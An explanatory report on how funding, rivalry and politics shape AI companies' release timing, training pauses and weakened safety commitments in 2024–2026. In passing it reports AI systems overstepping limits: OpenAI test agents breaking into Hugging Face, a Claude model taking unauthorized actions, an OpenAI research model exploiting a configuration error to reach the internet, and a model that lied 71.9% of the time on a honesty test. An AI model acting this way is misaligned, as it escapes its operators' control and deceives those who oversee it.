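Both sums are large, but Anthropic could have paid either. With no revenue for six months, it would have had $35 billion in operating expenses. If it had also paid the full $69.8 billion due over the next year, some of which is already counted in those expenses, it would still have had about $27 billion left. The listing and the accompanying share sale then brought in more than $100 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) found that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire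 Hathaway, had more cash at the end of June.

A shortage of cash did not force Anthropic to release models quickly in 2026. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft.

Anthropic's bills become harder to cover after the first twelve months, with $377.7 billion due between then and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the company would be $48 billion a year short before paying any salaries, and its September cash would cover that gap for less than three years. Anthropic can therefore afford one six-month delay, but not a lasting end to its growth.

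Anthropic also chose to take on these bills. It usually books computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), so it must guess what it will need to keep up with its competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude. Competition between developers led to many of the contracts, which now make it expensive to stop competing.

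### Data-centre debt

Lenders are involved because suppliers and data-centre owners often borrow to buy the chips. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). Broadcom has promised to cover the difference if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt.

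Suppose Anthropic defaults when the debt stands at $40 billion, and the chips sell for $15 billion. Broadcom has promised to make up any shortfall below $29 billion, so it pays the lenders $14 billion and they lose the remaining $11 billion. The lenders therefore want Anthropic's revenue to hold up. They can't rely on finding another tenant, because fewer companies use these chips than use Nvidia's.

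Another agreement ties the cost of borrowing directly to revenue. Anthropic may pay part of its rent by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, which can convert them into Anthropic shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet the contract's revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, receiving $49.4 billion of shares for $42 billion of debt.

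Postponing a model could trigger these terms, which gives managers a reason to release it sooner, but the terms are unlikely to determine the date alone. The extra interest is only 2.5% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, and Anthropic didn't expect to sell any of the notes before its listing, according to TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026). A developer with the same debts and little cash would be in a much weaker position. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use while its costs are largely fixed, and that the company warned that slower growth could lead to defaults.

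A lender or supplier could agree to suspend the revenue conditions when a developer holds back a model for safety reasons. It would probably charge for this, and would want an independent tester to confirm the danger so that the developer couldn't use safety as an excuse for poor sales. Contracts that a developer can cancel at short notice would also help, but short-term computing contracts currently cost Anthropic significantly more.

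### Before a funding round

A company about to sell shares has a reason to show growth even if it has plenty of cash. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to The Standard. Anthropic's shareholders would have to sell 4.1% of the company at the higher valuation, or 5.4% at the lower one, to raise the $81.3 billion that its listing later brought in. A popular new model released at the right moment could be worth billions to the shareholders.

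The timing of releases fits this explanation. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that both companies published warnings about AI, released new flagship models and filed confidentially for a listing within the same two weeks in June 2026. In September Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model, ten days after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down and a month before the company filed publicly.

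Anthropic describes its releases as a "continuous and overlapping cadence", according to Wang and Soni. When a company releases models that often, one of them will come shortly before almost any funding round. Gompers could look for this kind of timing across 433 listings, but only a few AI developers have come close to listing. Better evidence that funding rounds affect release dates would be releases that sped up before each round and slowed after it, or a board paper that gave the round as the reason for a date.

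Public shareholders can't order Anthropic to launch a model. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Public shareholders affect the release date mainly through the price that managers expect them to pay for shares.

### Shortened tests and late documents

Developers usually release a new model with a system card or model card that describes how they tested the model and what dangers they found. Outsiders can't check the tests until they have the card, though a late card doesn't prove that the tests were short.

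The fullest account of a rushed test concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. In July the *Washington Post* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had set the release date in advance and invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. The team that checked for catastrophic dangers squeezed its tests into a single week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

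The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which opened the next day, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its August system card, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as borderline medium, a level at which its rules permitted release. OpenAI's managers chose the date, apparently because of a rival. Neither newspaper reported that an investor had asked for it.

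In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported a similar rush at OpenAI. Eight people familiar with the company's testing said that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model designed to reason through problems step by step. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient.

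The newspaper attributed the hurry to competition. Less than two weeks before the launch, Altman had announced that OpenAI would release o3 separately instead of folding it into a later model as planned. OpenAI had also just agreed a $40 billion funding round. SoftBank, the lead investor, could reduce its share if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year, but it did not make its funding conditional on o3. The evidence therefore suggests that managers were responding to rivals, although they may also have wanted to please their new investors.

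That same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and so didn't need one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. She also said that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made about $100 billion in profit the year before and did not need a funding round. Doshi's explanation suggests that Google was responding to rivals, though Alphabet's shareholders may also have wanted it to catch up with OpenAI.

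In late June 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI would release Grok 4 just after 4 July, though he said it still needed one more big training run. On 8 July, xAI deleted antisemitic posts by an earlier version of Grok, and it still launched Grok 4 the next day. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for not publishing a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

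Of these cases, Grok 4's release is the clearest example of a single manager setting the date. Musk controlled xAI, and the company had announced $10 billion of new debt and shares about a week before the launch, so it did not need Grok 4 to complete that round. However, $5 billion of the round was debt, which gave xAI another reason to start earning money from the model.

None of these reports identifies an investor who demanded an early release. Investors may still have influenced the timing, because managers who own shares know that a successful launch will raise the company's value, even if no investor asks them to hurry. But Google hurried without needing outside money, and OpenAI and xAI hurried just after securing it, so rivalry explains these cases better than pressure to close the next funding round.

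Boards could reduce the pressure to meet a release date by forbidding executives to announce one until the tests are complete. Late safety reports are easier to address by law. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety report no later than the release. But the law sets no minimum time for testing, so a developer could comply with a report on a single week of tests.

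## How investors responded when AI companies slowed down

If investors punish caution, an AI company that delays a model should see its share price fall, or new investors should demand a larger stake for the same money. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work while seeking money in 2026, so that year is a rough test of this idea.

How far a company's share price falls should depend on how much money investors think a delay will cost it. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter. Losing every sale for six weeks would have cost it about $8 billion, or 0.5% of the $1.5 trillion at which it later listed. Share prices often move by that much in a day, so investors could dislike a short pause without visibly affecting the price. But if they thought a delay would let rivals permanently take 5% of Anthropic's future profits, they should value the company at about $75 billion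 less.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it paused some training for several weeks |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development, and OpenAI postpones its listing |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
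| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus, which mentions a training delay |
| 19 November | Anthropic lists on Nasdaq |
| 30 November | Anthropic says the delay will last at least six weeks |

### The August pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. The pause covered models it was preparing to release, Axios reported in August. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

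Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The pause applied to the riskier training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security conditions before returning to its previous work. Anthropic therefore gave up work on products it could have sold, although Axios noted that neither company was stopping.

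Neither company was publicly traded, so there was no daily share price to show how investors reacted. However, Anthropic had already gone through a longer delay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic announced $65 billion of funding in May, while still holding the model back.

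That is some evidence that investors will tolerate a delay of months. But Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release to the public, and investors may have taken the warning as a sign that its technology was ahead of its competitors'. A delay that gives investors this impression can raise a company's value.

### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's postponed listing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

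1. Each leading AI company admits embedded evaluators, outside specialists with ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, but he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Neither company had delayed for nearly that long.

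On the same day, *Fortune* published an interview in which Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to list now. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that this delayed the listing until at least 2027. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk backed Amodei too, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

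Contracts tied to OpenAI fell 7% on the trading platform Hyperliquid, and those tied to Anthropic fell 2.8%, 张 reported in *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！社区热议*. The call to slow down concerned both companies, but only OpenAI postponed its listing, which may explain why its contracts fell further.

If traders valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, the figure then under discussion, a 2.8% fall was worth $56 billion, or seven times what the company would lose by making no sales for six weeks. Traders therefore seem to have feared more than a short pause. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic fell by about 4% on prediction markets in October, when it reported slower revenue growth. Although the two figures come from different markets, they suggest that one quarter of slower growth worried traders at least as much as a public call for the whole industry to slow down.

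AI-related shares also fell around the world on Monday 14 September, Randall reported. Chip suppliers have reason to fear a slowdown, because less training means fewer orders. Nvidia was nevertheless in talks to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic's listing. It later joined Broadcom, AMD and others in the $26 billion private share sale that accompanied the listing, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. These investors either did not expect Anthropic to cut its orders or thought the shares were worth buying anyway.

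### What investors expected

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya pointed out that a company must disclose the risks it knows about before it goes public. He said investors would demand a substantial discount if the companies' safety claims were true. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had invested in both companies, reported a "huge appetite to invest in the AI leaders", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Both could be right, since buyers may want shares badly and still pay less for them because of the risk. Gerstner also stood to gain if others believed demand was strong.

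OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC on 15 September that releasing advanced models more slowly would not undermine the company's business or its revenue growth. She said that even if development stopped, the world would already have a massive amount of intelligence available. Anthropic's heavy reliance on its newest models suggests that slower releases could hurt revenue, though OpenAI's customers may care less about having the latest model. Friar also had a reason to reassure investors, because OpenAI was trying to raise money.

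Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges did worry some of the start-ups that use the two companies' models, though the pledges' effect on the planned listings was unclear. A start-up might have promised its own investors a product that today's models cannot support. If enough such customers moved to a faster developer, the slower company would lose revenue even if its shareholders approved of the slowdown.

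Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would mind the calls for a slowdown, because the companies were not promising to stop training models or to use no more computing power. Randall reports that Anthropic had agreed to $517 billion of computing contracts in the eleven months to August, which supports Luria's view because it suggests the company did not expect development to slow much.

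Politics also gave investors reason to doubt that a slowdown would happen. Two of Amodei's steps depended on governments, but according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". An investor who knew this could reasonably have bought shares without expecting a slowdown.

张 found a more cynical explanation among traders, which is that the companies were preparing investors for lower spending. On this view, a company would rather say it is slowing down for safety than admit it is running out of money. This does not fit Anthropic well, given its large cash reserves, but it could apply to a company with less cash.

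Deirdre Bosa, a CNBC journalist, thought OpenAI's decision not to list followed from its own statements. A company that admits commercial pressure can make it move too fast will struggle to justify taking on quarterly reports and a constantly changing share price. Bosa also thought slowing down would weaken the basis of both companies' valuations. If she is right, investors influenced where OpenAI chose to raise money before they had bought any public shares. Staying private may, however, have left its managers freer to delay a model.

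### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI's next pause, on 20 September, was more serious. It stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause, but did not say so publicly until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had restarted both reinforcement learning and its internal use of the models. Anyone who traded on news of the pause during those three weeks did so after it had ended. Investors negotiating privately with OpenAI may have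 known that training had resumed.

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what OpenAI had authorized it to do. An eleven-day pause in training might never affect sales, but OpenAI cannot earn subscription revenue from a model it does not release.

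The valuations reported for OpenAI's fundraising nevertheless rose. In mid-September the company was in talks at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News. On 29 September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, up from a valuation of $852 billion in March. Raising $30 billion at $1.4 trillion would mean selling about 2.1% of the company, compared with about 3.5% at the March valuation.

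This is hard to explain if investors severely punish caution, but $1.4 trillion was the figure OpenAI wanted, and no one had paid it. The talks may also have reached that figure before investors heard about GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing is better evidence because investors bought shares after the prospectus had disclosed the training delay and warned that precautions could slow the company down. The share prices below come from Krudy (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, and Hindustan Times. The valuation for the price range comes from Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

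| | Price per share | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected range | $70 to $78 | $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion |
| Final price, 18 November | $83 | about $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | about $2 trillion |

Anthropic also increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million. At the middle of the expected price range, the original offer would have raised about $61 billion. The listing raised $81.3 billion, a third more. The shares then rose 34% at the first trade, giving buyers who had paid $83 a share a total paper gain of about $28 billion.

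So a company can announce a delay, warn of more, and still find investors willing to buy more shares than it planned to sell, and at a higher price. But nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth without its precautions. If investors would have valued it at $1.6 trillion had it promised never to delay a model, raising $81.3 billion would have meant selling 5.1% of the company instead of 5.4%, and newspapers would have reported a record listing either way.

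Palihapitiya's discount may have existed, but the investors who cut their valuation of Anthropic before the listing did so after seeing its finances, and the first trade made up the difference. The sceptics Krudy quoted did not complain about caution either. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald thought the valuation was too high, given doubts about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could hold off competitors. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher said buyers can often get a better price long after a company lists.

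Anthropic's growth is a simpler explanation for the strong demand. Its annualized revenue was $81 billion by the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to HeadTopics. Many buyers also had no view on safety. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds, which buy whatever is in their index, would take about 28% of the shares.

Share prices also give a selective picture of investors' reactions, because Anthropic chose to go public while OpenAI, which had filed to list, chose not to. If OpenAI held back because it expected investors to react badly to its pauses, the year's worst reaction may never have shown up in a share price.

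On the day of the listing, Amodei promised not to bend to business pressure and argued that the money raised would make this promise easier to keep. He also said that the hardest safety work was still to come and that Anthropic's staff would have to spend more of their effort checking its systems. The money does make a delay easier to afford, but a listing also lets the founders see every day what their shares are worth. Business Today reported that Amodei and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep more than $18 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $1.8 billion. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so the prospect of a personal loss may put more pressure on them than shareholders' demands.

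### A six-week delay

Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic gave details of the delay. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and make its behaviour more reliable, and that no security incident caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

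Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over a hundred more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It would extend the delay if its safeguards were not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up for only some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

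Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the delay as bad for the company, but admits that the shares may have risen because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of the day, which forced index funds to buy. Investors had also known about the delay since October, so most of its effect should already have been in the price.

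Investors reacted most clearly to a different part of Amodei's essay. He wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs to improve security, and that Claude had made this faster. Mynavi News reported that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day's trading. Some investors apparently took the essay, which was about slowing down AI, as a warning of how quickly AI could take customers from other companies.

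The delay had not affected Anthropic's current sales. The company released two models ten days before the listing, although it withheld some newer ones from general release. Starting to train a model in January instead of November reduces revenue only from the date the model would otherwise have gone on sale. Shareholders may accept a delay more readily while sales are strong than if revenue were falling.

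### Whether Anthropic will slow down alone

Investors had little to punish if Anthropic never meant to slow down much on its own. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not limit its pace further unless its rivals do too. He also thinks its main business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and notes that it expects to lose to competitors if it fails at this. A long delay would be very expensive for a company that believed this.

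Amodei's statements mostly support Mowshowitz. According to Semafor, he said earlier in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that he could not slow down unilaterally. In his September essay, the only commitment he made for Anthropic alone concerned the evaluators.

The six-week delay counts against the strictest version of Mowshowitz's claim, because Anthropic took it without waiting for anyone. So does a new rule Anthropic is trying out, under which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. But Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, on every leading developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still describes a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz therefore seems right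 about long delays, though Anthropic has shown that it will accept short ones on its own.

Outsiders cannot easily measure even short delays. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic described the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring lawsuits, so it probably did postpone something. But it decides for itself when its safeguards are ready and whether research falls under the 14-day rule.

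Embedded evaluators could check such claims, and Anthropic has started working with some. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. Until evaluators can confirm when a pause begins and ends, investors have to rely on the company's account of how much time it has given up.

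## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight safety promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included red-teaming (attacking their own models to find dangerous behavior), guarding the models against theft, and reporting what the models could and could not do. The White House set no penalties for breaking the promises and assigned nobody to check whether the companies kept them.

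Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

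The companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on their promise to label AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92.2%. But half of them made no models that generate images or sound, so they got the points automatically. The other half averaged 83.9%, which was still higher than the average for any other promise.

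The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. They averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero. These low scores are partly excusable, because some of the eleven hardly develop models and publishing details of security may help thieves. The eight companies that scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws have less excuse, because people won't respond to a reward they don't know about.

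All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared confidential safety information with the government.

These scores are based on published evidence, and the companies had promised to publish only some of it, so a company with a low score may have done good work that it didn't publish. A company can also score higher than its work deserves. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything, since a company may already have been red-teaming its models before it made them.

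OpenAI and Anthropic, which depended on funding rounds, scored slightly higher than Google and Microsoft, which could pay for AI out of profits. The scores therefore do not suggest that companies that rely on investors' money are worse at keeping promises, but with so few companies, a gap of a few points means little.

### Newer scorecards

By 2025 the most important promises were in the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies could have promised far more by copying existing practices, since one that matched the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

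This study measured what companies promised, not whether they kept their promises, which is hard to judge when the promises are vague. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists nine companies with conditions for halting a model's release and eight with conditions for halting its development. But Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss pausing, so a company can keep such a promise without pausing.

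The frameworks also put few people in a position to object. Only Anthropic's described in detail the role of a senior executive responsible for managing the risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits. In other dangerous industries, such executives and audits help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a broader scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies' safety practices on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each received a C, and Meta received a D+. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. The experts also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause.

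Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. The experts could also weight the evidence as they liked, so another panel might have given different grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the experts' opinions, because anyone can compare the old promises with the new ones.

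### When a rule got in the way

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, has collected several cases in which keeping a safety commitment would have delayed a product. Gallagher describes them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

In August 2025 xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe to be true. A week later it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it can only chat.

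In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and rated its hacking ability "High". At that rating, OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

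Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update made a model materially better. That same month it released a version of Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test. Google said this version ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1% on the same test. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been using that model all along.

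xAI's case is the clearest breach of the three, because the limit was numerical and the score was well above it. OpenAI may have believed its own interpretation of its rules, and Google may have done enough tests. In each case, the company itself decided whether it had broken its promise, and no outsider could overrule that decision before the release.

### Three promises rewritten

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it, as Anthropic did with the best-known promise in the industry. In October 2024, Anthropic repeated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under this commitment, Anthropic would have to pause if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

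Anthropic dropped that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company would still consider a pause, but its decision would depend partly on its competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. Anthropic moved the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs into a separate list of recommendations. It also committed to publishing a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

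Anthropic gave its reasons at length. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and later joined the company, gave a less familiar reason. Gallagher reports that he thought the old rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If finding danger would stop the company's work, everyone involved has a reason not to find it. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

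In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It argued that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI said that before weakening its safeguards, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the decision publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also said it would stay more careful than the other developer.

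Google revised its framework in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the new version with the previous one and found that Google could now justify a release by how little risk it added to what competitors had already created. Google also made one of its danger thresholds vaguer. The earlier threshold covered AI that could, for example, double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The new one used "historical rates" as the comparison and gave no number. Stelling and colleagues found no published explanation for changes of this kind.

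All three companies were reasoning about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. Suppose a rival's unguarded model would let 100 people build a weapon, and a second unguarded model would let another five do so. The second model's marginal risk comes from only those five people, but safeguards on it would also stop the first 100 from switching to it if the rival later repaired or withdrew its model.

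In its clause, OpenAI promised to stay more careful than the rival. Two companies with the same clause could not keep responding to each other by becoming less careful, because the less careful one would have no right to use it. But both could become almost as careless as the most reckless developer. Under Google's version, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, nothing specific prevents the company from becoming just as careless as that developer.

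### What caused the changes

Critics often blame investors for these retreats. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their frameworks once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Gallagher takes Karnofsky's account as a sign that Hermle and Leicht were right. But Karnofsky described pressure from the prospect of a commercially devastating slowdown, and didn't say it came from investors.

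A promise can give way for several reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Investors | Contracts or board papers that record investors' objections, or changes mainly at companies that need outside money |
| Rivals | Exceptions that apply only when rivals are less careful, and more caution when the company is ahead |
| Politics | Changes that follow a new law or a government's demand |
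| Technical judgment | Test results showing that the old rule measured the wrong thing, and a better measure in its place |

No contract or board paper of this kind has become public. Google and Meta also weakened their promises, even though they pay for much of their AI work from their own profits and their founders hold enough votes to defeat other shareholders. This is evidence against investors being the main cause. Managers at both companies may still have worried about the share price, but no investor could have threatened to withhold the money for the next model.

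The timing does not support the claim that investors pushed for these changes either. OpenAI changed its framework about two weeks after announcing a $40 billion funding round, and Anthropic changed its policy twelve days after announcing a $30 billion round. Investors who objected to a promise would normally insist on changing it before they agreed to invest. However, the companies may have told investors privately about the changes in advance, and OpenAI was due to receive much of its money later.

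The evidence for rivalry as the explanation is stronger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all included provisions about competitors in their rules, and Kaplan cited competitors as a reason. Anthropic also held back Mythos while it was ahead of its competitors, which fits this explanation. By mid-2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of an industry-wide pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would join one only if leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

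Rivalry is also the more comfortable explanation for a company to give, since it makes the weaker promise sound like someone else's fault. Investors may be part of the reason rivals matter. A developer that falls behind will find it harder to raise money, so its managers may fear investors' reaction even if no investor has complained. Separating the effect of rivalry from that of investor pressure would require knowing what Anthropic would have done if investors had guaranteed its funding for five years, however far behind it fell. Google comes closest to that position, and its behavior suggests that secure funding is not enough to make a company keep its safety commitments.

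Politics probably played some part. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth and that safety had made little progress in Washington. It had hoped the policy would encourage rivals and lawmakers to adopt similar rules, but it thought too few had.

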